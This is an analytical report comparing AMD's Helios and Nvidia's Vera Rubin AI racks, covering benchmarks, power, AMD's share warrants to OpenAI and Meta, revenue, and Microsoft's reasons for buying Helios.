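MLPerf is a set of standard tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies submit results under common rules, and other participants can examine them. Vera Rubin first appeared in the September 2026 round, Inference v6.1, but AMD entered the MI355X (Schilling 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*). The official results therefore contain no comparison with Helios.

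HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the 72-accelerator Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than Nvidia's GB300. AMD had the highest total on DeepSeek R1 with a cluster of 512 MI355Xs. Nvidia tested its GB300 and GB200 with 288 accelerators, so AMD's total mostly reflects the size of its cluster.

AMD tested the MI455X in its own laboratory in October and published the result on 12 November. Each accelerator produced 21,333 tokens a second running DeepSeek R1, up to 30% more than each Rubin in Nvidia's September entry, according to Peddie. That implies at least 16,400 tokens a second for each Rubin. With 72 accelerators each, Helios would produce about 1.54 million tokens a second and Vera Rubin at least 1.18 million.

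This is the best performance evidence for Helios so far, because AMD ran the test on real hardware and compared its result with a published one. Peddie points out that AMD did not submit the result to MLPerf and that the test used the Offline scenario. In that scenario, all requests are available at the start and no user is waiting, so the operator can make batches as large as memory allows, which suits the MI455X particularly well. The test does not show how many users the rack can serve at a given speed.

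A 30% lead is also larger than the hardware's speed alone would explain, since the MI455X is 15% faster at low-precision arithmetic and 21% faster at reading memory. Larger batches could account for the rest, and so could tuning, because AMD tested after Nvidia's result was public. Nvidia's software had made its systems up to 1.6 times as fast since the previous MLPerf round, so another round of tuning could erase the lead.

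The test may not be good evidence about the rack's network either. At 4 bits, R1's weights take roughly 350 GB, which fits on one MI455X but needs at least two Rubins. AMD could have run 72 separate copies of the model with almost no traffic between accelerators. ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) describes the test as taking place within a Helios system, which is compatible with either separate copies or a model split across accelerators. An operator with short requests might well choose separate copies, but they would leave only about 80 GB per accelerator for caches.

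InferenceX, the benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously with open software, would be a better test of ordinary serving. SemiAnalysis reported no MI455X result in July, and no InferenceX comparison of the two racks appears to have been published by early December. Microsoft and the other four customers with Helios racks have not published speeds.

### Nvidia's advantages

Nvidia designed its own scale-up switch for a rack of 72 accelerators. Each switch chip carries 28.8 terabits a second, exactly 400 gigabits per accelerator, whereas AMD's Broadcom switches have unused lanes. Since the October cut, Rubin uses a sixth less bandwidth than Nvidia's design allows. Latency may be Nvidia's more lasting advantage. According to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*, Nvidia claims a third of the latency of off-the-shelf Ethernet alternatives and ten times the packet rate. The comparison does not mention Helios,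 which uses off-the-shelf switches but a specialised protocol for its accelerators.

Latency matters mostly when tokens are generated at very high speeds. DeepSeek R1 has 58 expert layers, and each token requires 116 trips, one to the experts and one back at each layer. An extra microsecond per trip adds about 0.12 milliseconds per token. This delay is negligible at 50 tokens a second for each user, when a step lasts 20 milliseconds, but it takes up 12% of the 1-millisecond step at 1,000 tokens a second.

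Rubin can also store weights in a compressed 3-bit form and expand them through a lookup table as it multiplies, which the MI455X cannot do. Reading weights at 3 bits instead of 4 raises Rubin's effective bandwidth for weights by a third, to 25.6 TB/s, compared with 23.3 TB/s for the MI455X. The compression does not speed up reading the caches, and three bits may be too few for some models.

Nvidia's rack is easier to build because, unlike Helios, it has no cables inside its trays and no retimers on its backplane. This should help Nvidia make racks in volume, and Shan and colleagues expected in July that Vera Rubin would serve tokens at scale before Helios.

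Nvidia may have only a short head start. It describes Vera Rubin as in full production, but ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), citing ServeTheHome, links the revised specifications to the arrival of the first production hardware, which would put that arrival only around the end of October. AMD's customers had their first racks running by 3 November, and Supermicro began shipping Helios systems at about the same time. Neither AMD nor Nvidia seems to have published rack counts, so how far Nvidia leads in volume is unknown.

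Power could matter more to Azure than any of this, because the operator of a data centre with a fixed power supply wants the most tokens per megawatt. Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubins for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts each, including supporting equipment. An MI455X alone can draw up to 2,500 watts, so 40,000 of them at full draw would use the whole 100 megawatts and leave nothing for CPUs, switches or cooling. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's figure relies on power-management software that Nvidia says lets a site install up to 40% more accelerators, and AMD's figure is a maximum that chips will not draw all the time. Still, if Helios needs 20% more power per accelerator, it loses most of its advantage on paper at a site short of electricity.

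### Special hardware for fast decode

Nvidia also offers a separate rack of Groq 3 chips for decode. Each chip has about 500 MB of on-chip memory and reads it at about 80 TB/s, according to Hashrate Index. That is more than four times as fast as Rubin reads its HBM, but the memory is so small that R1's weights would fill about 670 chips even at 4 bits per weight.

Nvidia therefore splits each layer of the model between two kinds of hardware. The attention step needs every user's cache, so it stays on the Rubin accelerators with their large HBM. The experts need only their weights, which the Groq chips hold. For each token, the data passes from Rubin to Groq and back at every layer. Nvidia projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with trillions of weights, but its specification page does not make the baseline clear.

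In response, AMD announced in July that it would work with Cerebras, which makes very large, fast AI chips, to combine Cerebras machines with Helios for services that need extremely low delay. Shan and colleagues expect a simpler division of work, in which one system processes the prompt and the other writes the answer. This requires one transfer of the cache per request, rather than two per layer. Microsoft has not announced either combination as part of its Helios agreement.

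### Which work suits which rack

| Work | Rack it probably favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very large models with many long conversations, at up to about 50 tokens a second | Helios | More HBM left for caches |
| Batch jobs with no user waiting | Helios | AMD's October test, if others can repeat it |
| Agents that often pause | Vera Rubin | Three times the CPU memory for saved caches |
| Answers at hundreds of tokens a second | Vera Rubin with Groq | Faster memory for weights and lower latency |
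| Models of roughly 290 to 400 GB | Helios | Fit on one accelerator, not two |
| Smaller models | Whichever is cheaper | Speeds within about 20% |

Which rack is better for training is less clear. Helios has faster 8-bit arithmetic and more scale-up bandwidth, but a large training run also depends on thousands of accelerators working together for months. AMD has no public record of running Helios at that scale for that long, so Vera Rubin is the safer choice for now.

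Helios's advantages for large models also depend on software that can spread a model's experts over many accelerators. Shan and colleagues cite an Nvidia test on a GB200 rack in which spreading the experts over 16 or 32 accelerators, instead of 4 or 8, raised throughput per accelerator by as much as 2.28 times. An Azure customer who could spread experts this widely on Vera Rubin but not on Helios would lose far more by using Helios than the 15 to 30% that AMD's hardware offers.

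## AMD's standing against Nvidia in cloud AI

Microsoft's Helios order is much smaller than OpenAI's and Meta's, if outside estimates are right. OpenAI and Meta have each agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and AMD has promised each company a large number of its own shares if it does so. AMD's AI hardware sales are growing fast as a result, but Nvidia's are still about 25 times as large.

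### The other Helios commitments

Most of the announcements give a size in gigawatts. To compare them with orders counted in GPUs, the table uses an assumed figure of 3 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of CPUs, switches and cooling. One gigawatt then powers about 330,000 accelerators.

| Customer | Announced | Stated size | Accelerators | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | about 2 million | Fixed total, but only the first gigawatt has a start date |
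| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 GPUs | 50,000 | Fixed number for a first deployment |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 GW | about 2 million | Fixed total in AMD's announcement, "up to" in Meta's |
| Microsoft | 20 July 2026 | Not disclosed | 65,000 to 145,000 (outside estimate) | Unknown |
| Anthropic | 22 July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | up to 670,000 | "Up to" |

The OpenAI and Meta agreements cover several generations of chips, so much of their combined 12 gigawatts will not be Helios racks with the MI455X. OpenAI's first gigawatt was due to start in the second half of 2026. In July AMD narrowed the start to the fourth quarter, with deployments accelerating through 2027. Anthropic's agreement is for up to 2 gigawatts, but press coverage often omits the "up to", and Shan and colleagues also write that Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts.

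Adding these figures together could double-count capacity, because a rack that Oracle or Microsoft buys for OpenAI's use may also count towards OpenAI's 6 gigawatts. The roughly 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 across all customers is also much less than one would expect from the headline totals.

Meta's commitment is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. According to Shan and colleagues, most of Meta's MI455 orders are for a cut-down version with four compute dies instead of eight and six memory stacks instead of twelve. Each stack has 8 layers of memory instead of 12. At 3 GB per layer, that leaves 144 GB per accelerator, a third of the standard 432 GB. Meta's engineers chose this version for recommendation systems, which pick the posts and advertisements that users see. Shan and colleagues report that TBD Lab, Meta's group for frontier models, has no interest in it. They expect AMD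 to lose a lot of volume at Meta because of this choice, unless it can persuade the lab to take the full chip.

### How the warrants work

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares at one cent each, and later gave Meta one of the same size. The price is so low that the shares are practically free, but the customer has to earn them:

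1. The customer buys accelerators and pays for them in cash.
2. The first block of shares vests, meaning the customer gains the right to them, once the first gigawatt has shipped. Further blocks vest as purchases rise towards 6 gigawatts.
3. Each block also requires AMD's share price to reach a set level. For the last block, that level is $600.
4. The customer has to meet technical and commercial milestones as well. It can then take the shares and keep or sell them.

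Shan and colleagues put the maximum rebate at close to 105%, which would mean that a customer gets back more in shares than it paid for the hardware. At the top share price, the warrant is worth

160 million × $600 = $96 billion

For the rebate to be 105% of the purchases, 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware would have to cost about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. But at the reported Helios rack price of $69,000 to $76,000 per accelerator, 2 million accelerators would cost roughly $140 billion to $150 billion, and the rebate would be about two thirds of that. Shan and colleagues may be assuming a large discount or counting only the part of the price that AMD receives. Either way, the rebate is very large by industry standards.

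The share rebate is far from certain. If a customer buys 3 gigawatts at $15 billion each and half of its shares vest, but AMD's stock is at only $300, those 80 million shares are worth $24 billion, about half of the $45 billion it paid. The customer also pays for the hardware long before it can collect the full rebate, and must still pay for buildings and electricity. Shan and colleagues' joke that AMD is practically giving the racks away is true only in the best case.

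The two warrants would dilute AMD's other shareholders. Together they could add 19% to AMD's share count, which its first-quarter earnings imply is about 1.65 billion. Those shareholders would probably not mind much if the share price reached $600, which would value AMD at about $1 trillion. The warrants cost AMD no cash, and they give OpenAI and Meta a reason to want AMD to succeed. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the November call with a translated transcript, notes that the warrants cause large swings in AMD's official profit without affecting its free cash flow.

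### Whether Microsoft got one too

Neither company has announced a warrant for Microsoft. Shan and colleagues apply the 105% figure only to OpenAI and Meta, though they also mention an equity-based rebate for Anthropic.

The lack of an announcement is good evidence against a warrant as big as OpenAI's, because an American company generally has to file a notice when it agrees to privately issue shares equal to 1% or more of its stock. It is weaker evidence against a small warrant. For AMD, 1% is about 16 million shares, and on OpenAI's terms an order of $5 billion to $10 billion would earn 9 million to 18 million, so it might not require a notice. Microsoft could also have negotiated an ordinary discount, which nobody would have to disclose.

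Microsoft might also have a reason to buy that has little to do with its own view of the chip, though this is speculation. If OpenAI is the main user of Azure's racks, as Shan and colleagues expect, Microsoft's purchases might help OpenAI's AMD shares vest. OpenAI could then afford to pay Microsoft more for AMD capacity than the racks would otherwise be worth.

### The gap in revenue

Both companies reported record quarters in November. These are the main figures, from Kovar for AMD and from NVIDIA (2026):

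| | AMD, quarter to late September | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Growth in a year | 97% | 110% |
| Increase in a year | $4.2 billion | $56 billion |
| Gross margin (non-GAAP) | 56% | 74.9% |

Nvidia's data-centre business is nearly 13 times the size of AMD's, but this understates its lead in AI, because much of AMD's revenue comes from server CPUs. AMD does not publish the split, but according to 东方财富网 it told analysts that AI revenue would overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. AI must therefore have made up less than half of its data-centre revenue in the third quarter, or less than about $4.3 billion. On that basis, Nvidia sold at least 25 times as much. Nvidia's figure includes some CPUs and a lot of networking equipment, so the ratio for accelerators alone would be somewhat lower.

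AMD's server CPU sales more than doubled, while its total data-centre revenue rose 97%. The rest of that revenue, mainly from accelerators, must therefore have grown by less than 97%, more slowly than Nvidia. Up to September, then, AMD was not gaining on Nvidia in AI, despite its record sales. These figures are a weak guide to 2027 because Helios had barely started shipping.

The fourth quarter should look better. If AMD's other businesses hold steady, its revenue forecast of about $17 billion implies roughly $12 billion from data centres, and more than half of that will come from AI.

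AMD expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, with data centres contributing over 80% of that revenue. Its 2026 revenue should be about $52 billion, which implies at least $94 billion in 2027, including $75 billion from data centres. AMD also expects server revenue to double. If servers account for half of the roughly $33 billion in data centre revenue in 2026, they will bring in $33 billion in 2027, leaving about $42 billion for AI. Spread over 3 gigawatts, that is $14 billion per gigawatt, which suggests that Shan and colleagues' implied price of $15 billion is closer to what AMD receives than the reported price of a rack.

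### AMD's gain and Nvidia's loss

AMD could add the $42 billion in revenue it expects across its whole business without taking sales from Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, which covers most of 2027. Nvidia's revenue for the last three quarters of its current fiscal year, including the forecast for the final quarter, totals $342 billion. Growth of 75% on those three quarters alone would add more than $250 billion, about six times AMD's expected increase.

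If both forecasts are right, AMD's share of the two companies' AI revenue will rise from under 4% to perhaps 6 or 7%. That would be a big change for AMD but would barely affect Nvidia. Shan and colleagues, who are optimistic about AMD, also stress that AMD's gains need not mean poor results for Nvidia.

AMD and Nvidia are both growing in Azure. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, lists Azure among the first clouds to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. An AMD Helios rack takes a sale from Nvidia only if Microsoft could have bought a Vera Rubin rack instead and Nvidia had no other buyer for it. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it loses no sales to Helios. That could change quite quickly if supply catches up with demand, because a data centre has a fixed amount of power, and any power used by Helios racks is unavailable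 to Nvidia's.

### How Microsoft's accelerators divide

Nobody outside Microsoft knows exactly how many accelerators it has, and Omdia's estimates for 2024 are still the best starting point. The table shows these estimates with and without Maia because SemiAnalysis doubts that Microsoft used the first Maia in production.

| Basis | Nvidia | AMD | Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, with Omdia's Maia count | 62% | 12% | 26% |
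| 2024, without Maia | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Spending in the first year of Helios (rough estimate) | 89 to 94% | 6 to 11% | Not included |

AMD's share of Microsoft's combined AMD and Nvidia accelerators has almost certainly fallen since 2024, because Microsoft bought few or none of the next two Instinct chips. Even if Microsoft had bought no more Nvidia accelerators in each of 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, AMD's share would have dropped from 17% to about 6%. The actual share before Helios is probably lower.

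The last row of the table compares spending rather than chip counts, because one MI455X does the work of several older chips. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. The same share today would be about $23 billion a quarter, but Microsoft spent about $21 billion on all short-lived equipment in one quarter of early 2026. A reasonable guess for its Nvidia spending is therefore $20 billion a quarter, or $80 billion a year. If the Helios order is worth $5 billion to $10 billion and arrives within a year, AMD would get 6 to 11% of what Microsoft spends on the two suppliers. That would return AMD to roughly its old position in Azure, or slightly below it.

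### Is the product now good enough?

Microsoft may have returned because AMD finally has a competitive machine, which is the explanation most flattering to AMD. Morgan considers AMD competitive with Nvidia in hardware "without question", from chips to whole racks. Shan and colleagues once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia in AI accelerators. They now give it a great chance, provided it can speed up rack production and find enough machines for its own software teams.

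Microsoft passed over two AMD chips that came in eight-accelerator servers, then returned for AMD's first 72-accelerator rack, which removed the most obvious weakness of the older machines. Switching from Nvidia to AMD is also getting easier. Lisa Su told analysts that an Anthropic engineer, with Claude's help, got a new model running on MI355X racks in a weekend. Even the chip Microsoft mostly skipped can therefore now run a frontier lab's software.

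Orders from several of AMD's other customers are weak evidence of its standing against Nvidia. OpenAI and Meta stand to recover much of their spending in AMD shares, and Meta mostly ordered a chip that its frontier lab does not want. Microsoft's order is better evidence if it came without a warrant for AMD shares. But it is fairly small and only for inference, so it shows little more than that Microsoft again thinks AMD's hardware is good enough for some of its inference, as it did in 2023.

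### Bargaining power over Nvidia

Morgan also offers a less flattering explanation, which is that the big cloud companies "desperately want an alternative" to Nvidia to keep pressure on it and reduce the risk of relying on one supplier. They have therefore helped AMD with its software.

Buying from AMD could plausibly save Microsoft money if it leads Nvidia to lower its prices. If Microsoft spends $80 billion a year with Nvidia, a 1% price cut would save it $800 million. That equals 8 to 16% of the estimated Helios order, so Microsoft could overpay for AMD's racks by that much and still break even. Nvidia has plenty of room to cut prices. With a gross margin of 74.9%, it spends about $25 to produce goods it sells for $100, while AMD spends $44.

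So far Nvidia's results show no sign of such discounts. Its official gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year in which AMD signed all five of these customers. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer, but rising memory prices and the cost of launching a new rack could easily explain that. The big discounts on public record come from AMD. Nvidia's results don't rule this explanation out, because a company-wide margin could hide a better deal for Microsoft alone, and buyers can use their leverage to get earlier deliveries instead of lower prices.

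Microsoft's plans go further than they would need to just to put pressure on Nvidia. A modest order and a working port of its main models to AMD hardware would be enough for that. Fitting AMD's networking chips into Azure Boost takes years of engineering and would make AMD harder to drop, which would weaken Microsoft's position in its next negotiation with AMD.

### Shortage

Perhaps Microsoft needed more accelerators than Nvidia could supply. Morgan wrote in July that both makers had long since sold their entire 2026 output. By November, AMD's management had said that demand still exceeded supply, and Nvidia had raised its commitments to its suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

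Some Helios racks add to the world's supply of accelerators, although buying from AMD may partly just move the shortage around, because AMD needs the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia. Shan and colleagues point out that AMD makes its compute dies on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, while all the competing accelerators use the 3-nanometre one. AMD can also use HBM4 that is too slow for Nvidia. Microsoft therefore gets capacity that it could not have bought from Nvidia in the same quarter at any price.

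A shortage of capacity alone did not make Microsoft buy AMD chips that it considered unsuitable. In 2025 it was also short of capacity, yet it rented Nvidia accelerators from smaller cloud companies instead of ordering the MI355X in volume. The shortage more likely explains why Microsoft signed the Helios agreement in 2026, before anyone had run the system at scale, whereas a buyer with a choice might have waited a year for proof.

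If Microsoft buys from AMD mainly because Nvidia's products are in short supply, its orders should shrink when Nvidia can deliver on time. Microsoft should order AMD's next rack, the Helios 500, planned for 2027, if the product itself is the main reason. In 东方财富网's transcript, Su describes work with several frontier labs on deployments of that generation but does not name Microsoft.

### Microsoft's own chips

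Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in October 2025 that the company wanted to run mainly on its own chips in the long term. If it does, the progress of Maia, Microsoft's own accelerator, will matter more than the competition between AMD and Nvidia in Azure.

Designing their own accelerators appeals to cloud companies because it avoids most of the $75 that Nvidia keeps from every $100 of sales. They still have to pay for manufacturing, memory and usually a design partner. If Microsoft spent the same $25 on production and got a chip half as fast, it would pay $50 for work that costs $100 on Nvidia's chip. Design and software cost nearly the same for ten thousand chips as for a million, so the company saves money only at high volume.

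Microsoft uses Maia more narrowly than the chips it buys, for inference on a small number of models that it runs itself, including OpenAI's. Microsoft claimed that Maia 200 had 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it had at the time. Azure customers who bring their own code mostly want CUDA, or at least something their existing tools support, so Maia is of little use to them.

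Maia threatens AMD more directly than it threatens Nvidia, because Helios and Maia compete for Microsoft's own inference work, while Nvidia also has training work and rental customers, which are much harder to take away. If Maia 300 performs as Microsoft hopes, a follow-on order for Helios is one of the easiest things for Microsoft to cut.

Maia's record is the best reason for doubt. The first version seems to have contributed very little, and Microsoft has not published the second one's share of its traffic. A chip designed for today's models may also be poorly suited to the next ones, whereas Helios and Vera Rubin can run almost anything. According to 东方财富网, AMD's management describes the choice as a trade-off between cost, flexibility and deployment time.

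OpenAI, another AMD customer, is also developing its own accelerators. It agreed in October 2025 to develop 10 gigawatts of them with Broadcom, more than its 6 gigawatts from AMD. Kovar reports that OpenAI chose AMD's EPYC Turin processors as the host CPUs for the first of these machines, so AMD will still earn some revenue from them. But a server needs far fewer CPUs than accelerators, and each CPU costs much less, so AMD will earn only a fraction of what it would from a Helios rack.
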